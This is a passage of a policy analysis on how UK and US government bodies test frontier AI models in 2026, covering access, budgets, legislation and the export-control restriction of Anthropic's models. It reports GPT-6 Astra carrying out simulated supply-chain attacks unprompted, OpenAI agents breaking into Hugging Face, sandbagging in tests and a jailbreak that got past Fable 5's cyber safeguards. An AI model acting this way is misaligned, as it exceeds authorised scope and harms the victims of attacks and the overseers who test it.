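In September the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for similar behaviour in simulations with no real targets. It counted how often the model, without being asked, carried out a supply-chain attack, which involves tampering with software that the victims rely on. On 28 September the institute reported that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rate as 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

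OpenAI had drawn a more favourable conclusion from its own tests. In Astra's system card, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, OpenAI wrote that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Both results can be correct, because everyday coding gives a model few reasons to attack anyone and the institute ran its test with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. But a customer who read only the system card would have missed the institute's result, an important exception to OpenAI's conclusion.

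Here the institute contributed a test that OpenAI had not reported itself. OpenAI gave the institute early access to Astra and permission to run it without its filters, since the public product refuses advanced cyber requests.

### What changed as a result

Labs do listen to the institute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the institute found. A UK government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, credits the institute with helping companies fix vulnerabilities before models come into wide use. But labs have their own reasons to fix flaws that criminals could exploit, so their willingness to accept free, expert help does not show that they would give up a profitable release because the institute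 objected.

The Astra test suggests a limit to what the institute can do. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had the model before release. But OpenAI had already released Astra by the time the institute published its finding, and British law gave the institute no power to delay the release until OpenAI dealt with the problem.

The institute's influence is clearer inside government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the state's cyber-defence agency. In October 2026 ministers asked both bodies to work with the culture department on ways to contain incidents involving AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

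The institute also has direct access to the prime minister. In a letter to Andy Burnham dated 29 November, it warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham quoted the letter to MPs the next day and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The institute has a lot of influence over ministers for a research body, but ministers have little legal power over a lab's decision to release a model.

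The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that the institute's pre-release work had not prevented xAI's chatbot, Grok, from producing over 3 million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Ministers have not disclosed whether xAI gave the institute the model, and the voluntary system leaves MPs unable to find out. The example is therefore a stronger criticism of that system than of the institute's technical work.

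### When access stopped

In early September Anthropic declined to give the institute its newest model, Mythos 5.1. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier AI from then on. De Zoete confirmed the refusal in his letter to the committee. Anthropic said it declined because the model was available only to a set of US organisations.

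Later that month, the cause looked broader than one company's decision. Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them, and a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior US official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before they went to partner countries, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

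On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited conversations with the US government but added that a country reliant on "someone else's technology" had to be clear-eyed about how permanent any outcome would be, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports.

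The interruption may have been small. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, and Mythos 5.1 is the only model it is publicly known to have missed. But the episode suggests that labs do not decide alone whether to cooperate. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI were willing to continue, their own government could suspend and later restore their contribution to the British coalition, and neither the institute's skill nor its good relations with the labs could prevent that.

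### The argument over a law

Before it took office in 2024, the Labour Party pledged in its manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the minister responsible, said that the government would make the labs' voluntary testing agreements mandatory, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. No such bill appeared, and the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill.

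Ministers argue that Britain already regulates AI where people use it. They cite existing regulators, new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and the institute's voluntary work. Another argument for keeping that work voluntary is that it relies on the labs' trust. In his letter, de Zoete attributed the institute's access to its "trusted relationships" with the labs. A lab that trusts a tester may switch off its filters, explain odd results and accept unforeseen requests. If the tester could fine it, the lab might involve its lawyers and provide only what the statute required. Parliament could reduce this problem by giving the legal powers to a separate regulator and leaving the testing to the institute, although a lab might still worry about what the institute passed on to the regulator.

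The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, took the opposite view on 14 September. It called for an AI bill, mandatory transparency and a single AI regulator able to enforce the rules, according to LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns*. It complained that current law focuses on those who use AI rather than those who design it, and that regulators have no power to test systems before release. Ten days earlier, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had written to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform in July (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

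Britain has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI and none devoted to it. In February their representatives told the human rights committee that they needed more funding and closer cooperation, and that statutory powers alone would not be enough, as Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports. The institute has expertise and money but no legal powers, so there is an obvious case for combining its expertise with a regulator's powers. LabourList proposed making the institute itself the regulator.

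Parliament's informal oversight of the institute is also weak. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the committee's chair complained to de Zoete that a request to meet in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The delay is a minor failing, but the institute tests in confidence and advises ministers in private, so it needs some outside scrutiny, which a statute could specify.

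Supporters of a law have made several attempts. In the spring, a group of MPs backed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers shut down British data centres in an AI emergency, but the government rejected it. Such a power would have little effect on a model running abroad. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind the amendment, then introduced a separate bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines by a system's capacity to damage national security by overriding human authorities. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to progress far without government support. In the House of Lords, Lionel Tarassenko proposed amendments to the cyber bill that would give the institute statutory powers, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. At the time, the government was resisting another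 peer's proposal for a single cyber regulator.

Ministers have shifted their position slightly since September. On 12 October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and said that the cyber bill might cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, replied that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers (IT Pro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). She added that any reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services that fall victim to an incident.

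Burnham's statement on 30 November followed the same pattern. He wants independent experts to be able to check developers' work, and he plans to seek international agreement on this when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. At home he asked the labs to be transparent and offered them the institute's help. The cyber bill will require essential services, data centres and some IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but the announcement mentions no frontier AI bill. The labs may not be the main obstacle to such a bill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for AI legislation in a November essay that included testing, auditing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026).

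### Applying the two tests

The table shows how the resource condition applies to the institute and the rest of the British government. The last column is about a binding rule on the labs, such as a ban on releasing a model before it passes a safety test.

| Resource | Testing with the lab's cooperation | Testing without it | Enforcing a rule on labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Not needed | Missing | Missing |
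| Money | Enough | Enough | Probably enough |
| Expertise | Enough, though July exposed gaps in monitoring | Mostly enough; a weakened model may be hard to spot | Technical skill, but no experience of enforcement |
| Compute | Enough, using the lab's servers for closed models | Enough for open-weight models | Enough for open-weight models |
| Access to models and records | Enough while the lab shares them | Open-weight models and public products only | No right to either |
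| Deployment channel | Not needed | Not needed | Labs and cloud companies control it |

Britain can test frontier models adequately when labs cooperate. The institute designs difficult tests, finds flaws that labs acknowledge, and reached a conclusion about Astra that OpenAI's own summary did not convey. But it depends on labs to give it enough time with each model.

Relying on developers' permission for access is not adequate in a conflict, at least for closed models, and Mythos 5.1 is an example of that failure. The institute can download open-weight models without asking. In 2026 it compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models and found the two open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

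Britain fails both tests for enforcement. A lab can give the institute a model, staff time and computing credits, but not the legal authority to punish the lab. If a lab breaks a voluntary commitment, the institute can publicly criticise it or ask ministers to intervene. Existing regulators can act on some harms, such as illegal images, once a product is in use, but this power does not let them control the release of a dangerous model.

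A statute could fill the first row of the table and would help with access, provided that the institute could tell when a lab had handed over a weakened model. The institute has started working on this, and in one study it tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test). The harder problem is that the leading labs are American companies or, like London-based Google DeepMind, belong to one. If the US government again told them to withhold a model, a British regulator could fine them for obeying or shut the model out of the British market. Either penalty would turn a dispute with a lab into one with the United States, and a lab that was fined might still withhold the model.

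## The US testing centre: voluntary agreements and a small budget

Most of the leading labs are American companies, so the US government, unlike Britain's, could regulate them without risking a dispute with another country. So far it has relied on voluntary agreements with the labs for testing. The federal centre that runs the tests has skilled staff but far less money than UK AISI, and in 2026 it lost two directors and stopped publishing its model assessments.

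### Three names since 2023

The Biden administration set up the centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute within NIST, part of the Commerce Department. Its early leaders included Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI and became the institute's head of AI safety, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. He still held that post in the summer of 2026.

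The Trump administration first planned to rename the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. An early draft of the announcement gave it largely the same responsibilities as before, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). In June 2025 the administration instead chose the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which dropped the word "safety". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The centre still continued to test frontier models for much the same dangers.

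In September 2026 President Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and by mid-October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists duties that closely match those the Commerce Department gave CAISI in 2025. The centre evaluates American and foreign models, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also represents US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

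The centre therefore has to look for faults in the labs' products while defending the labs against foreign regulators. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving it from the Commerce Department to the Department of Energy, War or State, because Commerce's main purpose is economic growth, which could sometimes conflict with safety.

### What the agreements give

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements in August 2024. The centre later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. Tom's Hardware describes these five as all the major American labs, although Meta is not among them.

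NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements that let the centre evaluate models before public release, test them again afterward, and do research with the labs. Labs frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from other agencies can join the evaluations, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts.

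The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Officials who know how a weapon works often cannot discuss the details elsewhere, so they need such a setting to judge whether a model's instructions would help someone build one. Few private auditors could offer both weapons expertise and security clearance.

By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. This is a lot of work for a small office, but the evaluations may have differed greatly in length and depth. NIST also did not say in its announcement how often a lab changed a model or delayed its release because of a result.

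NIST says the improvements that labs make to their products are voluntary. Transformer says nobody in the federal government or at the labs is legally obliged to listen to the centre.

There is little public evidence that the centre has influenced labs. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities but list none found by the US centre. The centre may have reported problems that the labs left out of these documents, especially if the tests were classified, but outsiders have no way to know.

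The centre needs no agreement to test open-weight models. It has assessed GLM-5.2, for example, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

### Ten million dollars or fifteen

The centre received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The statement that accompanied the 2026 spending law allowed "up to" $10 million, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. NIST as a whole received $1.85 billion, so the centre's share was at most about 0.5%.

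It also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government technology. The loan covers two years, so it adds about $5 million a year. The table lists these sums alongside the larger amounts that members of Congress have discussed.

| Amount a year | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's appropriation | Received in fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 |
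| $5 million | Half of the two-year loan | Temporary |
| $20 million | H.R. 9363, a bill to give the centre a basis in law | Approved in committee, not enacted |
| $100 million | The estimate of the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte | Proposed as an amendment, then withdrawn |

Reports disagree about how far US funding is behind Britain's because only some count the loan. Transformer counts $15 million for the American centre and puts the British institute's budget at almost six times that. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) counts only the $10 million appropriation, which it puts at about one-eighth of the British budget. At an assumed exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, UK AISI's £66 million is about $86 million, which is 5.7 times $15 million and 8.6 times $10 million.

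The eightfold figure is the better guide to the long run, because the loan will end. Both figures probably exaggerate the difference somewhat, since experts from other agencies take part in the centre's tests and presumably stay on their own agencies' payrolls. But the British institute has more than three times the centre's staff, according to Transformer, so accounting does not explain the whole gap.

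Congress has not settled the centre's budget for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, and had passed none of its regular spending bills by that date. A stopgap law keeps spending largely at 2026 levels until 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026), so the centre has probably begun the year at its old rate of about $10 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST in general terms, but the bill it accompanies is still a proposal.

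### The budget against one model's compute bill

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, reported that GPT-6 Astra used over $220,000 of compute in all its attempts at 68 open mathematics problems. That comes to about $3,200 per problem. As a share of the centre's annual appropriation, the total is:

$220,000 ÷ $10,000,000 = 2.2%

The centre's entire appropriation would pay for about 45 exercises of this size a year, with nothing left for staff. At the same price, the 40 evaluations the centre had completed by May 2026 would have cost $8.8 million, most of one year's appropriation.

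The comparison illustrates the scale of the costs but doesn't give the price of a safety test. A safety test can cost less than the mathematics did, because a model may answer a question about a dangerous chemical in seconds, whereas open mathematics problems reward very long attempts. It can also cost more, because testers may have to repeat long tasks with and without safeguards, or try many ways of prompting an agent. The centre may not have to pay for the compute if the lab supplies free access or credits. OpenAI's $400,000 of credits for the inquiry into its July incident equalled 4% of the centre's appropriation.

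The centre can pay for one large test. It would struggle to pay for many such tests on five labs' models, particularly if a lab stopped covering the cost. It also has to pay the people who design the tests and interpret the results. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July that the centre could use more resources. FedScoop reports that he wants it to recruit such people for temporary "tours of duty" in government.

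### What H.R. 9363 would change

The centre has no permanent basis in law, so an administration can reorganise it or cut its duties without asking Congress. H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give it one and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

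The version before the committee, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

Obernolte, a California Republican, called $20 million "insufficient" for everything the bill requires of the centre. He offered an amendment to raise the sum to $100 million but withdrew it, and he conceded that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needs. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the larger sum. Transformer reports that House rules stopped lawmakers from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

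The bill would make hiring easier by letting the commerce secretary appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the usual civil-service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. Obernolte proposed removing the limit of 15, then withdrew that amendment too because the right number was unclear. Fifteen well-paid specialists would be a substantial gain for an office of this size, but they would have to cover cyberattacks, several kinds of weapon, and models from at least five American labs as well as foreign models.

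The director would also gain a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This would address one of the centre's clearest weaknesses, its limited influence on government decisions. When the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, the centre seems to have tested the model involved only days beforehand, and Transformer found that the centre's evaluations had little effect on the outcome.

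The bill would keep testing voluntary and deny the centre any regulatory, rule-making or enforcement authority. The centre would need a company's consent to publish information the company had supplied, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities.

These limits could encourage labs to share more, for the same reason that UK AISI values its trusted relationships. They could also prevent a regulator from acting on what the centre learns. If a lab gave the centre internal records showing that its model could evade monitoring, the centre could warn the White House, but another agency could not use those records to restrict the model. The text does not make clear whether the centre's own test results would count as information from the company.

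The centre's resources are roughly adequate when labs cooperate. It has access to unreleased models, knowledgeable staff and enough money for a limited number of tests. The bill would make that position more secure, but the centre would still be inadequate in a conflict because a lab could refuse to hand over a closed model. The government has other powers, including export controls, but they belong to other offices. The bill's new section would expire after five years, and the centre would then need Congress to renew its legal basis.

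### Two directors and a halt to reports

The centre's authority depends heavily on its reputation, which suffered in 2026. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job, according to Tom's Hardware.

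The removal may make it harder to recruit others from the labs, because candidates now know that selling their shares may not satisfy the White House.

Chris Fall replaced Burns. He was an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. He resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). In November the centre still had no permanent director, and Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, was filling in.

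The centre also became less visible. In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. By August members of Congress were asking why. In late November the centre's page still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment as news, five months after the model's release.

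Publishing results is one of the few ways a testing body without legal powers can influence a lab. When UK AISI published its result on Astra, OpenAI's customers could read it. If the US centre finds something similar and tells only the lab and a few officials, the lab faces less pressure to respond. The centre may have good reasons to withhold parts of a report, such as instructions for bypassing a safeguard, but those reasons don't justify withholding every result.

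CBS News reported in September 2026 that the government had finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it. A common framework could establish, before the next dispute, how to measure the severity of a jailbreak.

While the text is secret, outsiders cannot tell which models it covers, what result counts as a failure, or whether a lab has complied. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a lab that knows the test questions could train its model to pass them. But the government could publish the scope, the timetable and the consequences of a bad result without revealing the questions.

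### Closer to the White House

According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the news site The Information reported in October on a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press about a looser arrangement, in which officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources.

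On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a new body he created to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its task is to keep the United States ahead in the technology. It also handles the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, operators of critical infrastructure and other groups.

Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names the force's four leaders. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is in charge. The others are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, so the centre has no obvious representative in the group.

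Critics told the Associated Press they fear that closer White House control will politicise the centre's work, and that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, thinks the choice of Clayton and Michael shows that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter, which favours secrecy and neglects risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Burns's removal supports the critics' concern, because his connection with Anthropic appears to have mattered more than his technical qualifications.

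Others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. This is plausible because an office inside NIST had little influence over the decisions on Mythos and Fable. The British institute has benefited from its access to the prime minister. An official who works beside the president's advisers may be able to warn them before they decide, which a report from NIST might not do.

Britain's experience suggests that a testing body can be close to political leaders and still publish openly. UK AISI advises ministers, yet it publishes results that embarrass labs and has published a detailed account of its own mistakes. Whether the American centre starts publishing again and whether its budget grows will help show which reading of the change there is right. By late November there was no visible sign of either, which favours the critics for now. But the centre stopped publishing in June, before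 the reported October plan, so the newer arrangement cannot have caused the halt.

### Why OpenAI wants a stronger centre

By August OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press. The company has an interest in this because the centre offers it voluntary tests by experts, and a favourable result could reassure customers. A larger centre might also weaken the case for a regulator that could block a release.

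But people without OpenAI's commercial interest have reached the same conclusion. Obernolte and Lofgren, from opposing parties, both favour far more money for the centre, and Kratsios agrees that it could use more resources. Labs also have a legitimate need for government testers, who can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and foreign hackers. A larger testing budget probably wouldn't harm the public by itself, so lobbying for one wouldn't be capture as Wei and colleagues define it.

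The two explanations are compatible, since a company can benefit from a policy that the public also needs. Whether the money comes with independence matters more. If Congress paid for the centre's compute, staff and publications, the centre would depend less on OpenAI's generosity. If Congress added money but let the administration decide what to publish and the labs decide what access to give, OpenAI would get better tests and the public might learn nothing from them. If OpenAI asked to be legally required to submit its models, that would reveal more about its motives, because the requirement would limit the company's freedom.

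### After the November elections

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 259 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The new Congress takes office in January. By the start of December, the result had not changed the centre's budget, leadership or legal powers.

The prospects for legislation have shifted, though. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is revising the FRONTIER Act, a broader AI bill she wrote with Obernolte, and may go ahead without him. According to a Politico report summarised by Lau and colleagues, her version would widen the reporting of safety incidents. Labs would also face audits and have to disclose information about recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors with little human involvement. Such rules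 would create more work for government experts, whether or not Congress assigned it to the centre.

More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. They plan to help write legislation and to advise Congress on the causes of AI incidents as they happen, drawing on contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks, a power that H.R. 9363 does not include.

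Lofgren's party will control the House Science Committee from January, which may help the case for a budget closer to $100 million. But if H.R. 9363 doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January, it lapses and its supporters would have to introduce it again. Even if a new law authorised the full amount, Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

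## Restricting a model's release: Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government forced two Anthropic models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI safety law, so officials used export controls against Anthropic and informal pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended within three weeks. A separate dispute over how the Pentagon may use Anthropic's Claude models began earlier and was still in court in November.

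### Anthropic's own limits on Mythos

Anthropic was the first to restrict Mythos. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and the programme gave defenders time to repair them before attackers had a similar tool. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes Fable 5, which came later, as the public version of Mythos 5.

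Government bodies got access by dealing with the company directly. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before letting anyone outside the company use Mythos, then extended access to government partners, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Anthropic also committed resources to securing critical software, at no cost to national security customers. The court cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA began deploying the model around April. The Cairo Review relays later reports that the NSA was using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

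OpenAI offered businesses and governments early access to its newest models for the same defensive purpose, according to The Portland Medium. In both programmes, the lab decided who could have a tool that might help protect or attack a power grid. An excluded operator could ask to join, but no public body had set rules for admission.

### The export-control order

On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone who was not a US national, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

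The government did not publish the order or explain its legal basis, although a US official confirmed that it existed. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that Commerce most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Among other things, the act lets Commerce tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce regularly sends such "is-informed" letters about specific buyers to companies that sell chips to China. The Anthropic order covered every foreigner in the world, which Just Security calls unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig also calls it the first known use of export controls of this kind. If Commerce did use its power over weapons of mass destruction, that power seems poorly suited to the reported concern, which was hacking.

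Most of what is public about the evidence comes from Anthropic. The company said officials were worried about a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to help with cybersecurity tasks its safeguards should have blocked, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow, said other models shared it, and complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's view. Axios reports that Amazon had told the government about the jailbreak. CAISI had apparently tested the model too. The government may also have had classified evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic was right to call the problem narrow.

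The decision formally belonged to the Commerce Department, but according to Transformer it was the outcome of a contest among people close to the president, including Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick apparently had less influence. Transformer also cites a Politico list of seven officials who took part in the early discussions. The list includes the national cyber director and the Commerce official responsible for export controls, but nobody from CAISI. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

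Commerce ended the order on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles had pressed the department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. It attributes the reversal to who prevailed inside the administration and mentions no new test result. Anthropic may also have fixed the weakness. Just Security had urged Commerce to publish the steps that would remove the threat, partly so other labs would know whether similar weaknesses could lead to the same restrictions.

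### The delay of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company would begin with a limited preview for a small group of partners, two people told The Information's Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Altman discussed the model with Lutnick the same day. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it was delaying the public release at the White House's request.

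The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy made the request, according to Quartz (2026). Officials wanted to test the security of new models before a wider release. Altman wrote in a memo to employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". About 20 partners would receive the models first, some through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud marketplace for AI models. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the approved organisations could also use versions with relaxed safeguards.

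It is unclear how much choice OpenAI had. Unnamed sources told Tom's Hardware that Lutnick had called Altman and warned him not to release the model without approval from government agencies. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, and that the White House had been able to preview GPT-5.6. After the restrictions ended, a White House official disputed that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", saying the company didn't need one, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

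All of these accounts could be true. OpenAI may have been legally free to release the model, but the government had just taken a competitor's best models off the market. An executive order of 2 June had rejected compulsory licensing and set up a voluntary arrangement for labs to give the government access to a model for 30 days before release. The government had not yet settled the standards for these reviews. In practice, OpenAI went through something close to the approval process the order had rejected.

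The general release came on 9 July, after a 12-day preview, according to Automated Home. Altman had told staff that the arrangement was not his "preferred long term model", but the day after OpenAI announced that a wide release was coming, he called it "a very productive process" on CNBC. His remark to staff may be closer to his real view, since OpenAI will need the administration's goodwill for its next model, which gives him a reason to praise the process in public.

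The table separates what a company or official has confirmed from press reports, most of which rely on unnamed sources.

| | Confirmed by a company or official | Press reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Mythos 5 and Fable 5:** who decided | The Commerce Department issued the order | Wiles, Bessent, Sacks and others shaped it |
| Evidence | Anthropic said the concern was a jailbreak | Amazon flagged it; CAISI tested the model |
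| How it ended | Commerce lifted the order on 30 June | Wiles and Bessent pressed for this |
| **GPT-5.6:** who decided | OpenAI delayed at the White House's request | Two White House offices made the request; Lutnick warned Altman |
| Evidence | No published test behind the request | The White House previewed the model |
| How it ended | OpenAI released the model; the White House denied having approved it | The administration lifted its restrictions |

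### What the state loses when a model is withdrawn

The Commerce Department wanted to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's models, but Anthropic had no way to block only foreigners, so American companies that used the models to protect their own systems also lost access for 18 days. An order restricting who may use a model works as intended only if whoever provides access can distinguish permitted users from barred ones.

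Some government agencies may have been less exposed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model after supplying it for the Pentagon's own systems. An agency with a similar arrangement could probably have kept using its model. But it would still have depended on Anthropic for improvements, because Anthropic replaces a Claude model with a newly trained one instead of updating it like ordinary software.

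The GPT-5.6 preview suited defenders better, since approved organisations could start work while the public waited. It also gave the government a say in who got access, which Anthropic had decided by itself for Project Glasswing. Officials can manage a review of 20 customers, but a model on general release may have millions. For anything larger than a small preview, they would have to set admission criteria and leave labs and cloud companies to apply them.

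The Cairo Review suggests that cloud companies may become "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI. In June, Amazon alerted officials to the weakness in Fable 5 and also distributed GPT-5.6 to approved customers. A cloud company can see how customers use a model and may notice a problem that the lab has missed or played down. It also has commercial interests, so the government needs people who can check its warnings.

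### The Pentagon as a customer

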